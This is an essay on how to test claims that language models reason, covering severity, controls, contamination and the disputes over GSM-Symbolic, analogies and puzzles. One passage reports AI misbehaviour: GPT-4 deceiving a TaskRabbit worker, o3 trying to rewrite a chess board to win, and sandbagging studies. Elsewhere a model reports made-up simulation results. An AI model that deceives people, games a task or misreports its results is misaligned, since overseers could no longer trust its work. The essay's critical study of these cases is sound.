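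Klayman and Ha also showed that testing expected cases often refutes a hypothesis more efficiently when the predicted event is rare. Suppose a model gets 1% of school problems wrong, and a tester thinks that negative numbers cause the errors. Problems with negative numbers also make up 1% of the total, and the model gets 40% of them wrong. It answers the other 60% correctly, so a problem with negative numbers has a 60% chance of contradicting the hypothesis. The remaining errors are spread over the other 99% of problems, where the tester would need about 165 attempts to find one. In general, when the hypothesis covers the same share p of cases as the event it predicts, expected cases are (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute it as other cases, which here is 99 times.

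That advantage depends on the hypothesis being about the right size, and the students' hypotheses were too narrow. People did much better in a 1980 version of the task by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, which Klayman and Ha describe. The experimenter called increasing sets "DAX" and all others "MED". The participants ran even fewer tests that they expected to fail, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and looked for examples of both. A tester can do the same by giving a rival explanation its own name and asking what evidence would support it.

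### How much a pass is worth

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1983) argued that the error rates of a statistical test allow an objective assessment of what a particular result has taught us. In later work she developed the idea of severity, which puts a number on how hard a test was to pass:

severity = 1 − P(a result at least this good, if the claim were false)

Suppose the claim is that a model can solve new problems of a certain kind, and the rival explanation is that it only recalls known problems. On a public test whose answers were in the training data, a model that only recalls would also get nearly everything right. The probability in the formula is then close to 1 and the severity is close to 0, however high the score.

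Now suppose the tester writes 40 new yes-or-no problems, on which a model that only recalls can do no better than guess. It gets each one right with probability one half. The chance that it gets 36 or more right is

[C(40,36) + C(40,37) + C(40,38) + C(40,39) + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ = 102,091 / 1,099,511,627,776

or about once in ten million tries. The severity is 0.9999999.

Most of that impressive figure comes from the assumption of one half. If the new problems closely resemble old ones, recall will get the model further:

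| Chance that recall gets each new problem right | Chance of 36 or more out of 40 | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in 10 million | 0.9999999 |
| 80% | 7.6% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 63% | 0.37 |

The calculation also treats the 40 problems as independent. If they were ten problems in four versions each, and the model always got all four versions right or all four wrong, guessing would get 36 or more right about once in 93 tries.

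A test can be severe against one rival explanation and useless against another. For example, testing a system on forty new problems rules out the possibility that it recalled those problems, but a clue in the wording could still give away the answers. A test's severity is also not the probability that the claim is true.

A claim that a model can't do something should be tested the same way. If a model fails a problem 20 times, the claim that it succeeds less than 10% of the time has a severity of 0.88, because a model that succeeds exactly 10% of the time would fail 20 in a row with probability 0.12. But if the answer is longer than the harness allows, even a perfect solver would fail every time, and the severity is 0.

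### What a failed prediction refutes

The length limit is an example of a general difficulty, known as the Duhem–Quine problem after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A hypothesis never makes a prediction by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, which we can write as A₁ to Aₙ. If the hypothesis H and all of these together imply a result E, and E does not occur, then logic tells us only that at least one of them is false:

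not E ⟹ not (H and A₁ and … and Aₙ)

A model's failure on a logic puzzle refutes the hypothesis H, that the model can solve such puzzles, only if other assumptions hold, such as that the prompt was clear, the grader recognised a correct answer, the model had room to write it, and the puzzle had a solution. Much of the argument over Apple's 2025 puzzle tests was about such assumptions. Interpreting a success also depends on assumptions, such as that the puzzle was not in the training data.

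Blaming an assumption for a failed prediction is legitimate when that explanation can itself be tested. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Some astronomers blamed the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on it, and calculated where such a planet would have to be. Observers found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. This was also legitimate because they could look for Vulcan, but nobody found it. In 1915, Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

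A tester who blames a model's failures on the length limit is in the same position as those astronomers. If the limit caused the failures, the failed answers should stop abruptly, and the model should succeed when the limit is raised. If the answers ended normally, or the model still fails with a higher limit, the failures count against the claim.

Someone who explains a model's failure by saying that the prompt "can't have been right", without saying what a right one would look like or how many prompts the model should get, is protecting a hypothesis from refutation. A sceptic who answers every success with "it must have seen something similar" is doing the same. Wason saw a version of this in students who reworded a rejected rule and seemed to think it was a new one. He compared it to magical thinking, in which people believe a failed spell would have worked if it had been pronounced correctly.

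Researchers can also rescue a hypothesis by correcting only the grading errors that count against it. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 problems right, and the grader misjudges 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. It will mark one right answer wrong and four wrong answers right, giving a score of 23. A developer who rechecks only the failures will report 24, while a critic who rechecks only the passes will report 19. Both have fixed real errors, but only someone who rechecks every answer will get the correct score of 20.

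### Anecdotes and missing controls

Research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s shows what can happen when a whole field collects successes. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, tell the story. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs. The researchers, some of whom raised the animals like children, interpreted the signs themselves and wrote down the most impressive ones. They did not work out how often a fitting combination would turn up by chance. (An ape looking at a bird on a lake might also just be naming the water and then the bird.)

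The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that chimpanzees could learn language, and he hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. But when he recorded Nim's sessions on video and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they expected. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace proposed that the apes had simply learned to keep signing until they got a treat. Funding for ape language research collapsed after he published his results in 1979.

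Terrace's trainers had repeated a mistake made in the early 1900s with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions they didn't know the answers to, and Hans failed. He had been responding to tiny movements by the questioner. The same control works for a language model that solves a problem over a long conversation. Someone who doesn't know the solution can write the follow-up prompts.

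Summerfield and colleagues' comparison concerns research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers do not want, and not tests of reasoning. They point to a well-known story in which GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. They also criticise a study of models cheating at chess for counting some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game when these could have been bad moves. They accept the study's conclusion for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. When researchers told models to give wrong answers and the models did so, the result could not distinguish strategic underperformance from following instructions.

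The comparison with ape-language research applies to claims about reasoning that rest on a striking transcript, but much less to those that rest on a computer-checked proof, which needs no sympathetic interpreter. AI researchers also have less excuse for selective reporting than Washoe's trainers, because they can run a model a thousand times and save every word. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the two fields differ in one important way, since apes' abilities were not changing, whereas a slow and careful study of a language model may be out of date when it appears.

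### Planning for refutation

Suppose a team believes that its model solves a new kind of yes-or-no scheduling puzzle by working through the constraints. Before testing it, the team lists other ways the model could get a high score. The puzzles may have been in its training data, or the phrasing of the question may hint at the answer. The team then looks for a control, a run in which the model should do badly if the team is right. For example, if the team deletes the constraints, a model that needs them can only guess.

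Next, the team writes down which results would make it give up the claim. It might choose a score below 30 out of 40 on the complete puzzles, or a score of 28 or higher with the constraints deleted, which guessing would produce less than 1% of the time. Without a written threshold, the team could easily dismiss a control score of 29 as luck. Recording such decisions publicly is called preregistration.

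Anyone marking the answers should not know which came from the complete puzzles and which from the control. Otherwise a marker who hopes for a particular result may accept a vague answer from one group but reject a similar one from the other.

The team can also invite someone who doubts the claim to help design the test. Summerfield and colleagues suggest such "adversarial collaborations". A critic will often think of a rival explanation the team has missed. If both sides agree beforehand on what each outcome would mean, neither can easily explain away the result later.

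### Whether AI models test their own ideas

Researchers now hand whole experiments to AI agents, models that use tools and act over many steps. When an agent runs an evaluation, its testing habits affect the result.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested those habits in a word-based version of Wason's game. A model might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have to discover that the rule is "animals". Its first guess will probably be narrower, such as "vertebrates", and it can learn that the rule is broader only by proposing something outside that guess, such as three insects. A second copy of the same model judged the proposals and guesses. Twelve models played 100 games each, with up to 20 turns a game.

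OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding 75% of the rules, and GPT-5-Nano did worst, finding 12%. Models that mostly tested examples that fit their current guess tended to do badly (the rank correlation with success was −0.78). Such tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's total, against 66% to 82% for models without reasoning training. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models succeeded mainly by trying to disprove their guesses. But they designed the game so that a player's guess would usually be too narrow, which is the only situation where a guess can be refuted only by examples that don't fit it. The finding might not hold in a game whose rules were narrower than the player's first guess.

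An obvious possible explanation for the failures is that the judge might have given wrong answers. To check this, the researchers had a person review one of the judge's test answers and one of its verdicts on a guess from each game. Errors in these had no clear effect on success, while the share of tests that the player expected to fit its rule had a large effect. But the check was weak because it covered so few answers. If a judge is right 90% of the time, about 65% of games with ten tests will contain at least one wrong answer, and checking one test per game will miss most of them. GPT-5.2-Chat provides stronger evidence. As a judge, it agreed almost perfectly with the human checker, yet as a player it still lost a quarter of its games. In 92% of those losses, it proposed at some point a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter, so choosing the wrong tests was not the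 only reason it failed.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing models' testing habits would make them more successful, which a correlation between the two cannot show. They gave 11 models a number game like Wason's, with and without advice that had helped people. One prompt told the model to construct the opposite of its last example in some respect, and another used the DAX and MED labels. The paper's summary reports that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but its model-by-model results show that this average fits only the six models running in "thinking" mode. For the other five, the "opposites" prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, and the DAX and MED prompt lowered it from 19% to 13%. Thinking mode itself also improved success, without making the models test more critically.

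Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a solution. They labelled the steps in a sample of the records. In 68% of the sampled records, the agent gathered evidence that it did not use, and in 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

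According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the sample contained 619 tasks, and a task counted toward the 68% if the agent ignored evidence even once, so a long and mostly careful run counts the same as a careless one. The rate was also higher on routine procedures (82%), where an unused result may do little harm, than on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the records and was also one of the three models tested. It agreed with human experts on about 96% of labels in a check of 25 records, but it could only label what the agents had written down. The study also gives no figure for human scientists doing the same tasks, and Summerfield and colleagues criticize this kind of missing baseline.

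The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2024 or 2025 and well behind current ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that newer methods make a large difference to one part of the job, working out how far evidence should change one's beliefs. They invented families of proteins, told models how likely each experimental result was for each family, and compared the models' updated probabilities with the exact ones from Bayes' rule. Every model did badly without reasoning, but with reasoning Google's open model Gemma-4-31B did as well as the exact calculation on the simpler problems.

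On problems too complex to solve by formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method needed, but it could not run one and sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run code, its probability estimates were close to correct.

These results are compatible with those of Ríos-García and colleagues. Filbry and colleagues gave the models every hypothesis and every result in one place and asked for updated probabilities, whereas the laboratory agents had to notice for themselves that a result mattered. A model may update its beliefs correctly when asked but fail to do so during a long task.

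Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that improving the harness, the software around the model, can fix this, because the choice of harness accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. However, they compared just two harnesses, and neither required the agent to record its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes one that does. An agent following its protocol linked every change of belief to a specific result, whereas an agent that only planned its work never explicitly updated a belief in response to evidence. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) also uses unresolved conflicts in the evidence to guide the agent's next hypothesis.

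A written record makes neglected evidence easier to find, but the agent can still misjudge the evidence it records. If an agent runs an evaluation in which a control should fail, it is safer to have a separate program run the control, compare the score with a threshold that people set beforehand, and withhold the main result if the control passes.

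## Testing whether a success came from reasoning

A model that solves a mathematics problem may have worked through it. It may also have recalled the answer, applied a memorised method to a familiar kind of problem, or continued the text in the most plausible way. Each of these rival explanations needs its own test.

### Recall of the answer

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) soon after the contest, to rule out recall. The models had to write full proofs, and expert graders marked each one out of seven. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%.

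Some of these models had done well on AIME, which requires only a numerical answer. DeepSeek-R1 had scored about 80% on the 2024 contest. Its low USAMO score doesn't show that its AIME score came from recall, because the USAMO problems were harder and required a justification for every step. A student who does well on AIME can still get close to zero on the USAMO. The study refuted the claim that these models could reliably write sound olympiad proofs, but it did not show how they had found their AIME answers.

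The result was out of date within months. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The models also had to write proofs for new problems there, and current models prove research results.

To measure recall, a tester would ideally change only whether the model could have seen the problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They built GSM1k, a new set of problems modeled on GSM8K, the set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Their writers produced 2,108 problems without using language models, and 1,205 of these passed the checks for correctness and difficulty.

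To check that the two sets were comparable, Zhang and colleagues showed people four old problems and one new one, and rewarded them for picking out the new one. People succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 tries, where guessing gives 20%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the difference may be luck. Next, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, but 14 people are too few to rule out a small difference in difficulty. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but both were too weak to solve many problems of either kind.

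The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. For a model near 80%, the difference between two sets of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance is a poor explanation for an 8-point drop. Models with bigger drops also tended to give a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems, as one would expect from memorisation.

But memorisation accounted for only a small part of the scores. The score of Microsoft's Phi-2 dropped by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. The strongest models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the originals. They note that Mistral Large was the only model from the French company Mistral without a drop. They think the company is unlikely to have removed test questions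 from the training data of its largest model alone.

New problems can rule out recall only until they might have entered a model's training data. Testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it, and Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so GSM1k can no longer rule out recall in current models. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* and keep the rest private.

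### Recall of a method

A model that solves new problems may still be following a memorised recipe for that kind of problem rather than working out what to do. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites an estimate that familiarity with a type of task raised GPT-3 models' scores on older benchmarks by about 20 points.

To look for memorised recipes, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. The researchers, most of them at Apple, made 50 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. In further versions they added conditions that lengthened the problem, or a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. They tested 25 models, including these four:

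| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitated reasoning steps from their training data and couldn't do genuine logical reasoning. Most of their evidence was weak for the strongest models. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview did about as well with two extra conditions as without them. Extra conditions also make a problem harder for any solver, because they add steps. A solver who gets each step right 95% of the time will get four steps right 81% of the time, but eight steps only 66%.

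### The argument over the drop

Mirzadeh and colleagues saw two signs of fragile reasoning when models solved versions of the problems with new names and numbers. Scores varied among the 50 sets of 100 problems, and most models did worse on average than on the originals. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues dispute both in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts.

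Some variation is bound to occur by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, its scores will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and about 95% of them will fall between 72 and 88. Gemma2-9B's scores spanned a little over 12 points, which is less than this calculation predicts.

The drop, which was 5.9 points for Phi-3.5-mini, is harder to judge. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the score on the original problems as exact and considers only the variation among the 50 new sets. The average of those sets has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the drop looks like 12 standard errors. But the original score came from just 100 questions, so it has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 3.2 points. With both errors included, the drop is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

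This second calculation doesn't account for each new problem having a matching original. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a statistical model to compare each original with its own 50 versions. They reran 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in eight, including Phi-3.5-mini, where chance alone would produce about one. The other 12 may also have been affected, since 100 originals are too few to detect a small drop.

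The direction of the changes seems to be stronger evidence. In the original study, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions. If each result were an independent coin toss, at least 22 models would score lower about once in 13,000 tries. But all 25 models answered the same original problems, and if those had easier numbers than the new versions, the scores would tend to fall together.

The original problems did have easier numbers. In one template examined by the ICLR Blogposts article, the original problem involved 62 toys and the new versions between 100 and 500. Using separate tests of addition, the article estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the larger numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference accounts for most of the model's actual drop. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated difference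 was only 0.8 points. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions had larger numbers across the whole set. When they allowed for this, the change in score was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Both groups of critics distinguish arithmetic slips from failures of reasoning. When Długosz and colleagues had models answer with a short program that did the sums, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect.

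Arithmetic errors do not fully explain the drop in scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If an answer takes four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 7.9. Długosz and colleagues could explain the drop in a Gemma model of this size only by patterns learned in training, but the drop was no longer statistically significant when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt.

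In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner that can solve a problem will always solve it when only the names are changed, so the reasoner's chance of success on each problem is either 1 or 0. This argument makes reliability part of the definition of reasoning, so even small variations in score count against reasoning. The researchers believe people's scores would vary very little on such simple questions, but they did not measure this.

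### Irrelevant clauses

The irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops, which difficulty with arithmetic can hardly explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

A reader might reasonably wonder why the problem mentions the small kiwis at all. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, tested whether such ambiguity caused the drops. Apple had not released its irrelevant-clause problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Models' scores dropped about as much on these as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. In one that failed, three of a player's baskets were later found to be worth two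 points instead of three, which may well change the total. On the 117 that passed, scores for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The experiment is good evidence that ambiguous clauses can produce a large drop, but weaker evidence about Apple's own clauses, which the researchers could not inspect. The filter was also a language model, so if models tend to misread the same clauses, it may have removed the ones that would mislead the models under test. The two models used as filters often disagreed, one keeping 12% of the clauses and the other 36%, though the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either. Neither study gave the problems to people, which would have been the most direct way to find out whether a careful reader ignores the clauses.

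Two findings in the original study suggest that ambiguity was not the whole explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. This should have made the intended reading clear, but Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. o1-preview also made a mistake that is hard to defend as a reasonable reading. When asked what a shopper should pay now, it used last year's prices because the problem mentioned that they had been 10% lower.

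### One puzzle, different numbers

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Neither N nor M was above 7, which avoids the objection about arithmetic.

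GPT-4 tried each of four versions 60 times with each prompt. It was right nearly every time on one version and wrong nearly every time on another. With 60 attempts, the standard error is at most 6.5 percentage points, so the difference is too large to be due to luck.

The researchers then asked three other questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original puzzle did well on these. They could evidently read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably combine these abilities.

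A solver with a general method should do about equally well on all four versions, so the results are strong evidence that these models had no such method for this puzzle. But four versions of one puzzle are a narrow basis for a broader claim about reasoning, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge the lack of variety. The puzzle also resembles a trick question, with M as the tempting wrong answer, so human scores on the same versions would be a better standard than the researchers' assumption that it is easy for adults and arguably even for children.

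The puzzle was public from May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved it almost every time but did badly on a similar, unpublished puzzle involving both Alice and Bob. To test whether training on the puzzle could cause this pattern, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of it. The model's scores rose from near 0% to near 100% on most versions of the original puzzle, but it still did badly on the unpublished one. Claude's results could therefore be explained by the puzzle appearing in its training data, though outsiders could not check that data.

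Early reasoning models did better but were still erratic. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%. A smaller model trained on R1's written reasoning scored 73% on AIME 2024 but 0.3% on the friends puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little and averaged above 70% on a group of related puzzles. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores don't describe current models.

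### Plausible conclusions

A model completes the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," with "Sam made dinner." The conclusion is valid, but two simple copying rules would also produce it. The model could pick the name that has appeared only once, then repeat the words that followed it.

Changing the second sentence to "Sam made dinner" distinguishes between the two explanations. Nothing now follows about whether Ann had lunch, because Sam might have made dinner anyway. But a system relying on the copying habits would still conclude "Ann had lunch."

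Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, ran this test on 13 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. The researchers combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of actions to make 7,600 valid prompts, and paired each with an invalid one. Most of the models usually wrote what the copying habits predict, whether or not it followed from the prompt.

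A test that used only the valid prompts would have made many of these models look good at logic. Scoring the prompts in pairs, and counting a pair only when both answers are right, prevents this. A model that only copies scores zero because it gets every valid prompt right and every invalid one wrong.

Gemma 3 1B completed far fewer of the invalid prompts in the predicted way, but that alone does not show that it used logic. When the researchers read the answers of such exceptions, they found other irrelevant or invalid conclusions. For example, the models had changed the tense of a verb or mixed the two actions and written "Ann had dinner."

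Chan and colleagues' conclusion applies to sceptics as much as to enthusiasts. Base models aren't trained to answer correctly, so their fallacies are poor evidence that they tried to reason and failed. Researchers also cannot assume that a chatbot built from a base model will make the same errors. The invalid prompts are also flawed because the word "Therefore" implies that a conclusion follows when none does. People commit this fallacy too, and a fairer test of people or models would offer "nothing follows" as an answer.

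Another control is to use untrue premises. "All cats are reptiles" and "Tom is a cat" together imply that Tom is a reptile, although ordinary text would suggest otherwise. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) generated 300 true-or-false problems with untrue premises and added irrelevant statements. They checked whether the models' answers were right and whether their written reasoning contained every fact and rule the answer depended on.

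They calculated that guessing would almost always score between about 41% and 59%. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, had nearly perfect scores. Those scores are hard to explain by plausibility alone, though none of the problems needed more than three steps of reasoning.

### Passing without solving the task

A model can get a passing score without doing the task. It may find the answers online, or produce something that satisfies a faulty grader. Changing the names and numbers in a problem does not help if the grader would also accept a wrong answer to the new version.

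Fodor describes a study in which researchers built a system that gave the same output whatever the question. It still fooled automated graders, including GPT-4, about 80% of the time. In the USAMO study, language models that marked the proofs also gave much higher marks than the human graders did.

Testers can cut off web access and read the record of what the model did. They can also run a system that cannot solve the task, to see whether the grader marks it as failing. Reading the answers that passed also helps. When Nezhurina and colleagues read the few correct answers from weak models, they found that some had reached the right number by entirely wrong steps, and they corrected the scores.

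### A dispute over analogies

In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported that GPT-3 could solve new analogy problems without any training on them. In one task, the letters a b c d change to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way, to i j k m. Other tasks used grids of digits, pairs of words and short stories. GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on most of the tasks. The researchers had invented the digit grids for the study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised their answers.

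However, letter puzzles have a long history in research on analogy, and the alphabet is among the most familiar sequences in any training data. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, and showed the new order in the prompt. People did about as well as before, but three GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the general ability that people have.

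The researchers addressed two common weaknesses of perturbation tests. They gave the altered problems to people as well, to check that the changes had not made the problems much harder for humans. They also asked the models simple questions about the new alphabets, such as which letter comes next, to check that the models could use the order given in the prompt.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems required counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved such problems about as well as people.

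This was a legitimate defence because they tested the assumption they blamed. But it also changed the claim from one about GPT-3 working alone to one about a stronger model with a tool. The counting explanation holds only if the code did the counting and the model found the rule.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell then tested the other tasks. Moving the empty cell in the digit grids hurt the GPT models much more than it hurt people. On the story problems, the models were sensitive to the order of the answer choices. Counting along an alphabet cannot explain either result.

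GPT-3's success on new digit grids still supports the claim that it could solve some unfamiliar analogies. The later results refute the broader claim that GPT-3 and GPT-4, working without tools, handled analogies as flexibly as people. Neither side tested current models. Kelly and colleagues wrote analogy questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, but none passed their quality checks, so the exam's scores are not evidence of how well current models handle analogies.

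### Current models on easy questions

On the easy questions that survived, the five best models scored about 97% on a single try and 86% on the strict measure, which requires sixteen right answers out of sixteen. Much of that gap comes from multiplying probabilities across attempts. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, all sixteen would succeed 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶).

The actual figure is higher because the failures cluster on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and would get four out of four on 97.5% of the prompts, so it almost always solved a given prompt every time or failed it every time. A model can therefore score lower on the strict measure and still behave very consistently.

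The variants could in principle expose memorised answers, but here the original prompts were also new, and models did about equally well on both. The variants can still show whether a success depends on incidental details. When one of the top 12 models had any failures in a family of four prompts, it usually failed on only one of them and solved the other three on every attempt. A model that lacked the skill altogether would tend to fail several.

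Models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and had little trouble with the rest. Kelly and colleagues had checked by hand that the family's logic was consistent. But their human testers saw only the first prompt in each family, so the variant may have been harder for people too. The testers also answered each question only once, so nobody knows how often a person would get all sixteen attempts right.

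Most of the wrong answers were visual errors, so the gap is mainly evidence about perception. On the strict measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only questions and 64% to 89% on questions with images. The benchmark has only two families on logical deduction. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 88.9% on the whole reasoning and language group, but that group has only 18 families, and the 95% interval runs from 72% to 100%.

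Changing how much a model reasons gives better evidence of how it succeeds. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. The extra computation evidently helped the model much more with carrying out procedures than with seeing. Some other models lost almost nothing at low effort, but a low setting does not always mean little reasoning. Gemini 4 Neon still used an average of 787 reasoning tokens, or pieces of text, per question.

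Current models sometimes follow a familiar template and answer the well-known version of an altered question. Such mistakes made up just under 1% of all attempts across the 18 models, even on questions picked to trip models up.

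## Testing claims that models cannot reason

A model that can reason may still fail a test because of something like a time limit or a faulty grader. Anyone who claims that a model cannot reason has to rule out such explanations with controls, as carefully as someone who claims that it can reason has to rule out recall.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports researchers' audit of their own study. An earlier version of the study had described models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, as structurally inaccessible. But the researchers' software limited the time for each answer, and many current models ran past the deadline because they write out long reasoning first. The original study lacked the simple control of trying again with a longer deadline.

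### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, which is what the speaker is able to do, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion. Testers measure performance. For a language model, that is the share of attempts p(c) that succeed under some condition c, meaning a particular prompt, set of tools, reasoning budget and harness. A claim of inability covers many conditions at once. If C stands for all the conditions that would give the model a fair chance, and t for the lowest success rate that would count as having the ability, the claim is that

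p(c) < t for every c in C

A low score under one condition supports the claim for that condition only, while a success rate of t or more under any of them refutes it. So whoever makes the claim has to say what C contains. "She can't multiply ten-digit numbers in her head" and "She can't multiply ten-digit numbers" are different claims about a person, and evidence for the first is very little evidence for the second. If C includes every prompt that anybody might ever write, no number of failures will be enough. (How long a tester should go on improving the prompt is a separate problem.)

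*GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but without extra reasoning they failed to recall about a third. Longer reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts that models couldn't recall directly. A tester who allowed no reasoning might have concluded that the models had never learned those facts. The study tested factual knowledge, but a test of reasoning can go wrong in the same way.

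Current models' mistakes on easy questions are mostly failures to show an ability consistently. The five best models on *Humanity's First Exam* scored well below 100% when every try had to succeed. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a lenient score that requires only one success in four tries, and all five models reached 100% on it. The models' mistakes refute a claim of perfect reliability, but are not evidence that the models cannot answer such questions.

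### Apple's four puzzles

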